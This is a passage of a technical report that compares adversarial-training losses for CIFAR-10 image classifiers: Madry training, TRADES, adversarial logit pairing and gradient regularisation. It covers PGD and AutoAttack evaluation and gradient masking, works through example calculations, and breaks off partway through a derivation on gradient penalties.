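# Comparing adversarial-training losses under matched settings: Madry training, TRADES, logit pairing, gradient regularisation and stability training

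## What are adversarial examples, and how is a defence scored?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a horse, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier then labels it "dog". Szegedy and colleagues and, separately, Biggio and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and it remains an open problem even for very small images.

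Some defences change the training loss, the number a network is trained to minimise. Madry training computes the loss on attacked images. TRADES and adversarial logit pairing add a penalty when an attack shifts the network's outputs, while gradient regularisation and stability training penalise sensitivity to small changes without running an attack. To compare these defences, researchers need to attack the trained networks in the same way and count the failures.

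### From an image to a loss

Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat, horse and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. The numbers range from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1.

A classifier turns those numbers into ten scores, one per class, called logits. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. If z(j) is the logit of class j, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

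p(j) = exp z(j) / Σᵢ exp z(i)

The cross-entropy loss for an image whose true class is y is then −log p(y). Suppose a photograph of a cat gets logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship, and ignore the other classes. The softmax gives cat a probability of about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the photograph had shown a dog, the same logits would give a loss of 2.13.

Training changes the network's weights to lower this loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise it.

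### How large a change counts

For an image x with true class y, an adversarial example is an image x′ within a distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a class other than y. A defence needs a stated limit like ε because an attacker who could change anything could replace a picture of a horse with a picture of a dog.

The two common distances are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so the ℓ∞ set of radius ε holds every image in which each value has moved by at most ε. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, each by a little. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can make small changes to many values or larger ones to a few pixels. The usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and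 0.5 for ℓ2. Neither set contains the other, because moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, while an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets one value move by half its range.

The 8/255 limit is mostly a convention. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained their CIFAR-10 networks against changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and others kept the number. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference, five of the six CIFAR-10 defences used a radius of 0.031, just under 8/255 (about 0.0314). Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around the established radii, which earlier authors had chosen so that changes within them should not alter an image's true label. The leaderboard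 flags entries that use 0.031. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255, against 20 for the ℓ2 test.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises this convention, arguing that changes of this size are unrealistically strong because even simple detectors pick out nearly all of the attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. If that is right, a perfect score at 8/255 would be about 90%. Their network reached 74%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

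Real attackers need not respect an ℓ∞ limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, still defend testing under such a limit because a defence that fails the test will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although passing does not imply that it is safe against them.

### Projected gradient descent

To find an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the point in the allowed set where the loss is highest. With full access to the network (the "white-box" setting), the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. If the loss were linear in the image, the best ℓ∞ attack would be the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step that moves every value by the full ε in its direction.

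Real losses curve, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign ∇L(xₖ, y) )

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, L is the loss, α is the step size, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. The projection Π moves the result back into the allowed set. For ℓ∞, it clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it performs gradient ascent on the loss.

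The step size and the number of steps determine how much of the set a run can cover and how finely. For training, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. A run that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the set in four steps, leaving three to move along it. Their hardest test used 20 such steps, hence the label PGD-20. More steps do not guarantee a stronger attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, often below the value that a better-tuned attack reaches.

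With a random start, PGD begins at a random point in the set instead of at the original image, so separate runs can end on different peaks. Restarts repeat the whole run from new random points, and the attack succeeds if any run does. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under one 40-step run and 90.4% with 20 restarts. They did not use restarts during training, because each image gets a new random start every time it is used.

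### Natural accuracy, robust accuracy and an upper bound

Natural accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. True robust accuracy is the share for which the classifier is right at every point of the allowed set around the image. Calculating this exactly for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sets is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so in practice robust accuracy means the share of images that the classifier still gets right under a particular attack.

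Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Any misclassified point that an attack finds proves that the image is not robust, but a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists around an image, but this bound is often far below the true figure, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

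A robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack, because the bound depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network had a natural accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD-20. Croce and Hein later reduced the figure for the group's CIFAR-10 model to 44.04%.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

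The bound is loosest under gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the network lacks useful gradients for an attack to follow. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined relied on a form of gradient masking, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. Madry training was one of the two defences that did not rely on it.

Large logits can cause masking. Multiplying the cat photograph's logits by ten, to 50, 30 and 0, doesn't change the classifier's answer, but it brings the probability of "cat" to within a few billionths of 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as that probability approaches 1, so PGD has almost no gradient to follow. At larger scales, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided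 the logits by a constant, which changed none of the classifier's decisions.

They designed AutoAttack to catch such cases without tuning by hand. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best value has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
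- Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this takes the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Rescaling all the logits leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
- FAB, the method of *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). It uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius.
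- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search: change a square patch at a random position, ask the network for its new scores, and keep the change only if the true class has lost ground to its nearest rival.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images, so accuracy against all four together can be lower than accuracy against any one of them.

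Of the four attacks, Square Attack exposes masking most directly. An attacker with gradients can do everything an attacker without them can, so gradient-based attacks should do at least as well. If Square Attack's random patches beat them, the gradients are misleading. In Croce and Hein's tests, one defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4% kept 39.99% under the first Auto-PGD attack and 32.34% under the second. FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

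Even Madry training can produce masking outside the setting it was meant for. Andriushchenko and colleagues took an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ changes and attacked it with ℓ2 changes of length 2.5. Its accuracy was 69.2% under one run of PGD, 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts, and 2.4% under a single run of Square Attack.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models without random components, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The AutoAttack figure is still only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Carlini and colleagues insist that a new defence also needs adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks and shows the lowest known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure.

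### What else can move the score

Besides the loss, training depends on hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter picks in advance. Batch size is the number of images used for each update of the weights. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and its schedule usually cuts it by a factor of ten once or twice during training. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update, which discourages the network from fitting the training images too closely. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance, taken either from the current batch or from running averages. Experimenters differ over which to use while generating attacked images.

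The experiments repeatedly use two networks, ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10. ResNet-18 has 18 layers, with shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output. WRN-34-10, a "wide" relative, has 34 layers, each about ten times as wide as in the basic design, and roughly four times as many weights as ResNet-18. Both are still in regular use, including in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). The choice of network affects the score. Using the same recipe for Madry training, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 and 52.19% for WRN-34-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*.

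Published scores are hard to compare because a gap in robust accuracy between two papers may come from the loss, from the way each group trained its network, or from the attack used. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, the original TRADES model kept 53.08% under AutoAttack, nine points more than the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model. The TRADES loss may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups also trained for different lengths of time. Pang and colleagues' survey of training settings shows that both used the same batch size, initial learning rate and weight decay, but one trained for 200 passes through the data and the other stopped after 76. Scores from different attacks are even harder to compare. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a large network with MART, a loss that treats misclassified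 images differently from the rest. The network scored 71.08% under PGD-20 and 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

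## How do Madry training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing differ as losses?

Each training step in Madry training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing has two parts. An inner attack first perturbs each image in the batch, and the optimiser then updates the weights with the perturbed images held fixed. The methods differ in which loss the attack increases and which loss the weight update reduces.

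Take an image x with true class y and its attacked copy x′. Let p(j) be the probability that the network gives class j on the natural image, and q(j) the probability on the attacked one. The matching logits are z(j) and z′(j). For a single image, the three methods are:

| Method | The attack raises | The weights lower |
|---|---|---|
| Madry training | −log q(y) | −log q(y) |
| TRADES | KL(p‖q) | −log p(y) + β · KL(p‖q) |
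| Adversarial logit pairing | −log q(y) | −log q(y) − log p(y) + γ · Σⱼ (z(j) − z′(j))² |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ p(j) · log( p(j) / q(j) )

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The multipliers β and γ set the weight of the second part of each loss.

The Madry loss compares the model's prediction on the attacked image with the label y. TRADES compares only the prediction on the natural image with y, and adds a robustness term that compares the two predictions with each other, whether or not either is right. Adversarial logit pairing compares both predictions with y and adds a term that compares them with each other.

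Cross-entropy is the KL divergence from the label, treated as a distribution with all its probability on the true class, to the model's prediction. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) uses this to write the Madry and TRADES losses as divergences. The Madry loss is the divergence from the label to the attacked prediction. The TRADES loss combines the divergence from the label to the natural prediction with the divergence from the natural prediction to the attacked one.

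### Madry training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues define the goal of training as

min over θ of E[ max over x′ of L(θ, x′, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights, L is the cross-entropy loss, E is the average over images and labels, and x′ ranges over the allowed set around x. They trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. The appeal is that a low value comes with a guarantee. If the loss is small at the worst point of every image's set, it is small at every other point too, and no allowed attack can succeed.

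In practice PGD stands in for the inner maximum, and one training step runs as follows:

1. Move each image to a random point in its allowed set.
2. Take K steps of PGD that raise −log q(y).
3. Compute −log q(y) on the resulting images and update the weights to lower it. The natural images play no part in the update.

The third step treats the attacked image as a constant, although a change in the weights would also change which image is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst point gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Its conditions do not hold here, because common network layers are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

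Madry et al. also tested how well PGD approximates the worst-case loss. For each of five test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points and recorded the final loss. The losses for each image clustered tightly with no outliers, although the peaks lay far apart. This can't rule out a rare higher peak that PGD misses, but it suggests that one run per image is usually enough for training. A single-step attack is not enough, because networks trained on FGSM images at the full radius learned to resist those images but had no robustness to PGD.

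### Splitting the robust error

TRADES starts from a different way of counting mistakes. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses two classes, labelled −1 and +1. The network outputs one score, f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) is zero.

An image counts towards the robust error if at least one point in its allowed set gets the wrong answer. This can happen in two ways. The network may already be wrong on the natural image, which is itself a point in the set. Or it may be right on the natural image, but the image lies so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change carries it across. No image can fall under both headings, so

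robust error = natural error + boundary error

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under PGD-20. Its boundary error was therefore at least 41.5%, meaning that most of its failures under attack were on images it classified correctly before the attack.

Reducing natural error can increase boundary error. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which x is a number between 0 and 1 and the true label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a switch. A classifier that always answers "+1" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, which is the best possible. TRADES has a parameter that sets how much natural error to accept in return for less boundary error.

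### From error counts to a trainable loss

Error counts have no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with a surrogate loss φ, such as the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), where a is the score multiplied by the label. The surrogate must be "classification-calibrated", meaning roughly that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the error count.

Let R be the robust error, N the natural error and B the boundary error. Let S be the average surrogate loss on natural images. N₀ and S₀ are the lowest values that any classifier could reach. The upper bound, their Theorem 3.1, is

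R − N₀ ≤ ψ⁻¹( S − S₀ ) + E[ max over x′ of φ( f(x′) · f(x) / λ ) ]

The function ψ depends only on φ and converts excess error into excess surrogate loss. For the hinge loss, ψ is the identity function.

The proof starts from the decomposition, R − N₀ = (N − N₀) + B. An earlier theorem by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe bounds N − N₀ by the first term on the right-hand side of the bound. For B, Zhang and colleagues drop the requirement that the network be right on the natural image, which can only make the quantity larger. This leaves the probability that some x′ gets a different answer from x, meaning that f(x′) · f(x) is negative. The surrogate is at least 1 whenever that happens, so its average is at least this probability.

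Dropping that requirement removes the label from the robustness term. It also makes the bound loose for images the network already misclassifies. The decomposition counts those images once, as natural errors, but the robustness term still penalises them if their predictions change under attack.

Theorem 3.2 shows that the bound is tight. For any gap between R and N₀, there are a data distribution, a classifier and a value of λ for which the two sides of the bound are arbitrarily close. So no smaller bound of the same kind holds for all data and all classifiers.

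The proof uses a distribution with only two points and a classifier that predicts "−1" for both. This classifier has no boundary error, and the robustness term shrinks towards zero as λ does. The example therefore tests the natural-error part of the bound but barely tests the new robustness term, so it does not show that the bound is close for a network trained on photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two sides of the bound on real data, training a network to tell the handwritten digits 1 and 3 apart. The sides differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice that error.

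The step from two classes to ten is even looser, and Zhang and colleagues call it a heuristic. They replace φ with a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy, drop ψ⁻¹, and move λ outside the surrogate, where 1/λ becomes the weight β. The theory therefore supports the general form of the loss, a natural term plus a penalty on changed predictions, but does not give a value for β. Their code page suggests values of β from 1 to 10. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, sets β = 6 on their recommendation.

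The heuristic may fail when there are many classes. Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, point out that the tightness result applies only to two classes, and they found TRADES unstable on ImageNet, which has 1,000. They attribute the instability to the KL term, which sums over hundreds of classes to which the network assigns very low probability. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the problem should be much milder there.

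### A TRADES training step

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes each batch through these stages:

1. Compute the natural predictions p.
2. Add a little Gaussian noise to each image, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.
3. Take K steps of PGD that raise KL(p‖q), keeping p fixed. On CIFAR-10 they used K = 10 and a step size of 0.007.
4. Update the weights to lower −log p(y) + β · KL(p‖q).

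The second stage adds noise because PGD could not move from the natural image without it. At that image, q equals p, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which would be zero at all ten steps. Madry training doesn't have this problem because the cross-entropy generally has a nonzero gradient at the natural image.

A tiny offset is enough because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The noise moves a typical pixel value by about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 scale, and the gradient there is very small, but the first step still moves every value by the full 0.007. Five steps can reach the edge of the allowed set.

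The attack in the third stage needs no label. Its implementation in the attack library Torchattacks accepts labels as an optional input but never uses them. Because the attack doesn't use the label, it searches for a different kind of image from the one used in Madry training. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as the image whose prediction differs most from that of the natural image. This need not be the image that most lowers the probability of the true class.

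The robustness term in TRADES needs no label, so the method extends easily to unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues note. Madry training first needs labels for those images, for example from another classifier.

The attack and the loss can be chosen separately. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on the Madry loss with the KL attack, and on the TRADES loss with the cross-entropy attack. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the swap lowered robust accuracy by about two points for Madry training and raised it by about one for TRADES. Reported comparisons of TRADES with Madry training usually change both the attack and the loss.

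In the fourth stage, the gradient reaches the weights through both predictions. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) splits this gradient into two parts, one with the natural output frozen and the other with the attacked output frozen. The update pulls the natural and attacked predictions towards each other.

The balance between the two terms in TRADES changes during training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the natural cross-entropy dominates in the first epochs (passes through the training data). This makes sense because an untrained network gives similar probabilities to every class, for clean and attacked images alike, so the cross-entropy is large and the divergence is close to zero.

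### Which way round is the divergence?

KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, and papers write the TRADES penalty both ways. *SORA* puts the natural prediction first. Gowal and colleagues put the attacked prediction first, as does *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* puts the attacked prediction first in its objective, but then expands the term into a sum equal to KL(p‖q). Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

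Some of the confusion may come from PyTorch, whose KL function takes its two inputs in the opposite order from the usual notation. The Torchattacks code passes in the attacked prediction first, so it computes KL(p‖q), the direction used in the table above and the calculations below.

A second mismatch is that Zhang and colleagues' general formula allows a cross-entropy between the two predictions in place of the KL divergence. The cross-entropy −Σⱼ p(j) log q(j) equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, which measures how spread out the natural prediction p is. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) shows that this entropy is constant when p is fixed, as it is during the attack, so PGD follows the same path with either loss. During training, p changes with the weights, so an update on the cross-entropy would also push the network towards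 more confident natural predictions.

### Adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added to the adversarial training loss a penalty on the difference between an image's logits and those of its attacked copy. They did so because ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give both the same label, but nothing in its loss indicates that the copy is closer to that image than to any other image of the same class.

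A training step in adversarial logit pairing begins like Madry training, with PGD raising the cross-entropy on the true label. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues instead used attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class. The weight update then lowers the cross-entropy on both natural and attacked images, plus the pairing penalty. They call the pairing weight λ, but this report uses γ because λ is the inverse of β in the TRADES paper. Kannan and colleagues set γ to 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

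Adversarial logit pairing also departs from Madry training by including natural images in the loss, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes is a break with the min-max problem. Kannan and colleagues included them to keep natural accuracy high. To measure what pairing adds, they used the right baseline, which is training on the same mixture of images with γ = 0. A comparison with Madry training would mix the effect of pairing with the effect of the natural images. The same review reports that PGD with enough steps defeats adversarial logit pairing.

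Unlike adversarial logit pairing, clean logit pairing runs no attack during training. It pairs each natural image with another chosen at random, usually from a different class, and penalises the difference between their logits. Kannan and colleagues tried it to see what the penalty did without attacked images, and were surprised by the high robust accuracy they measured on MNIST and SVHN. They suspected it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they call logit squeezing. Small logits can also weaken a gradient-based attack without making a network robust, so these results needed stronger tests than most.

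### One image under all three losses

Suppose the network has to classify a photograph of a cat as cat, dog or ship. It gives these classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the natural image, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 on the attacked image, so the attack has changed its answer to "dog". In practice the KL attack and the cross-entropy attack could produce different images, but using the same attacked image makes the losses easier to compare.

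The Madry loss depends only on the attacked probability of "cat":

−log 0.4 = 0.916

It would be the same if the network had been certain of "cat" on the natural image, or if it had been wrong.

For TRADES, the natural cross-entropy is −log 0.7 = 0.357. The divergence is

0.7 · log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.1) = 0.392 − 0.183 + 0 = 0.208

with the last digit reflecting rounding. The total is 0.57 at β = 1 and 1.61 at β = 6. With the divergence the other way round, the penalty would be 0.234 and the total at β = 6 would be 1.76.

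For logit pairing, if the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, the cat logit has dropped by 0.560, the dog logit has risen by 0.916, and the ship logit has not changed. The squared distance is 0.313 + 0.840 = 1.15. The loss is the sum of the two cross-entropies plus γ times this distance, or 1.27 + 1.15γ, which is 2.43 at γ = 1.

Training depends on how each loss changes the predictions, so these totals do not rank the methods. TRADES at β = 1 gives a lower total than Madry training on the same pair of predictions, but the lower total doesn't make the network more robust.

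The two losses have different gradients with respect to the logits. Suppose the network gives the correct class, "cat", a probability of 0.7 on the natural input and 0.4 under attack. Madry training pushes the attacked cat logit up with a strength of 0.6, the gap between 0.4 and 1. The TRADES penalty pushes it up with a strength of 0.3β, where 0.3 is the gap between 0.4 and 0.7. The Madry loss therefore keeps pushing until the attacked probability reaches 1, while the TRADES penalty stops when the attacked and natural predictions match.

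TRADES also acts on the natural prediction, where the cross-entropy pushes the cat logit up with a strength of 0.3 and the penalty pushes it down with a strength of 0.246β. The upward push is slightly stronger at β = 1, but the downward push is stronger above about β = 1.2 and nearly five times as strong at β = 6. The two predictions share the same weights, so an actual update mixes all of these effects. But the calculation shows how a large β can reduce natural accuracy, since making the better prediction less confident is one way to make the two agree. In the extreme, a network that gives every image the same probabilities has zero penalty.

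### What the pairing penalty counts and the divergence ignores

Adding 1 to all three attacked logits leaves the probabilities at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The cross-entropy and the divergence are therefore unchanged, but the squared logit distance rises from 1.15 to 4.87. Logit pairing thus penalises a change that affects neither the predicted class nor the network's confidence.

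The two penalties also weigh the classes differently. Lowering one logit of the natural prediction by 1 gives a pairing penalty of 1, whichever logit it is. The divergence is 0.116 if the lowered logit is for "cat", which has a probability of 0.7, and 0.035 if it is for "ship", which has a probability of 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues say on their code page, on theoretical grounds, that the second term should be classification-calibrated, in contrast to the squared distance in logit pairing. This requirement comes from their two-class theorem, and their ten-class loss is a heuristic extension of it. The theorem gives a reason to try the divergence first, but it does not show that a squared distance must do worse on CIFAR-10.

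### When the network is wrong before the attack

The losses differ most on images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Suppose the network gives another photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for ship, and an attack changes these to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

The Madry loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30, and it pushes the attacked prediction firmly towards "cat". The TRADES penalty is only 0.045, because the network is almost equally wrong on both images. It pushes the attacked prediction towards the natural one, which favours "dog". If the two predictions matched exactly, the penalty would be zero even though both were wrong. In TRADES, only the cross-entropy on the natural image, here 1.61, pushes towards the right answer.

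The TRADES attack searches for a large change in the prediction in any direction, and for a misclassified image the largest change may be towards the true class. If some allowed x′ had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its divergence from the natural prediction would be 0.373, about eight times as large as before. The attack would choose that image, and the penalty would then push its prediction away from "cat". The other half of the gradient would push the natural prediction towards "cat", so the overall effect is hard to predict. Adversarial logit pairing avoids this case because its attack uses the label. Its penalty also pulls the two predictions together, but both cross-entropy terms keep pushing them towards "cat".

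Some evidence suggests that robustness depends heavily on attacking misclassified images during training. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, describes the experiment behind MART. The researchers trained a network with 10-step PGD until it classified 87% of the training images correctly. They then repeated adversarial training but left the 13% it had misclassified unattacked, and the final robustness fell drastically. Leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unattacked had only a slight effect.

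That experiment concerns attacked images in ordinary adversarial training, so it does not test the TRADES penalty directly. MART combines the two approaches by applying a label-based loss to every attacked image and adding a KL penalty multiplied by 1 − p(y). The multiplier is 0.3 for the first cat photograph and 0.8 for the misclassified one. MART thus puts more weight on consistency where the network is wrong, but the label-based term keeps the attacked prediction from settling on the wrong class.

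### Cost per step

The attack uses nearly all of the compute. Every PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. Kannan and colleagues estimate adversarial training time by multiplying ordinary training time by the number of attack steps. Their ImageNet run used 53 graphics processors, three of them as backups, and took about six days.

With K attack steps, Madry training needs K + 1 forward-and-backward passes per batch, K for the attack and one for the weight update. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) describes the Madry update as using only the attacked images and the TRADES update as using both natural and attacked images. TRADES therefore needs K + 2 passes, plus one forward pass to compute the natural predictions before the attack. Adversarial logit pairing also needs K + 2. Clean logit pairing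 needs one, like ordinary training.

At K = 10, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing therefore take roughly 10% more compute than Madry training. The number of attack steps has a larger effect. TRADES with its original ten steps takes about 50% more compute than Madry training with its original seven, mostly because of the three extra steps.

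## How do gradient regularisation and stability training work without searching for an attack?

Gradient regularisation and stability training leave out the inner attack, the part of the other three methods that takes the most compute. Gradient regularisation penalises the slope of the loss at the natural image, which indicates how much a small attack could increase the loss. Stability training adds random noise to the image and penalises the resulting change in the prediction.

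### A penalty on the input gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to a CIFAR-10 image, written g below, has 3,072 values, each the rate at which the loss rises with one pixel value. PGD uses g to change the image. Gradient regularisation changes the weights to make g smaller, by adding its squared length to the cross-entropy:

−log p(y) + λ · ‖g‖₂²

‖g‖₂² is the sum of the squared entries of g, and λ (unrelated to the λ in TRADES) sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ favours a network whose loss is nearly flat around each training image.

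Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this kind of penalty in 1991, more than two decades before the work on adversarial examples in deep networks. They used a quadratic loss instead of cross-entropy and aimed to improve accuracy on new data. They called the method double backpropagation, after the way they computed the penalty.

Interest in gradient regularisation returned when researchers began looking for defences against adversarial examples. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), the early proposals had difficulty because training needs the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. They used approximations instead, such as a separate penalty for each layer.

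Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the quadratic loss with cross-entropy, which gives the formula above. To their knowledge, nobody had yet analysed double backpropagation as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST. The networks resisted transferred attacks well, in which the attacker computes altered images on one network and tries them on another. But they seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, which are a harder test. Ross and Doshi-Velez had also chosen λ by accuracy under a transferred FGSM attack, so their tuning favoured the easier test.

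### Double backpropagation and finite differences

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers. Ordinary training runs it once per batch to get the gradient with respect to the weights. Gradient regularisation needs more than one run per batch because the penalty itself contains a gradient.

Double backpropagation first works back from the loss to the image to get the gradient g. It then computes ‖g‖₂² and differentiates the result with respect to the weights, going back through all the operations that produced g. This requires second derivatives of the loss, taken once with respect to the image and once with respect to the weights. Finlay and Oberman (2019) found in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* that the method does not scale to large networks.

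They avoid it by estimating the slope from two values of the loss:

‖g‖₂² ≈ ( ( L(x + h·d) − L(x) ) / h )²

where d is the gradient divided by its own length and h is a small step. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass to get g, and from it the direction d.
2. Hold d constant and compute the loss at x and at x + h·d.
3. Form the penalty from the two losses, add the cross-entropy at x, and update the weights by ordinary backpropagation.

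Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, had used the same finite-difference method for the unsquared norm, with h = 0.001. Finlay and Oberman set h to 0.01. They found finite differences roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks and about 10% faster on networks sized for MNIST.

To defend against ℓ∞ attacks, they replace d with the signs of the gradient divided by √3072. The estimate then approximates ‖g‖₁²/3072, where ‖g‖₁ = Σᵢ |gᵢ| is the ℓ1 norm, and λ can absorb the constant. The new d is the direction of an FGSM attack, so the method does take one attack step, but a tiny one. With h = 0.01 and pixel values between 0 and 1, each value moves by about 0.00018, roughly 1/170 of the usual 8/255.

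Gradient regularisation is much faster than training with a full inner attack. On one GPU, Finlay and Oberman trained an undefended CIFAR-10 network in 2.1 hours, a gradient-regularised one in 5.2 hours, and one with seven-step adversarial training at 8/255 in 12.1 hours. On ImageNet, with four GPUs, gradient regularisation raised training time from 20 hours to about 33.

### Why a gradient penalty resembles adversarial training

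Suppose the loss is close to linear around an image. Changing the image by δ then changes the loss by the sum of the products δᵢgᵢ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ

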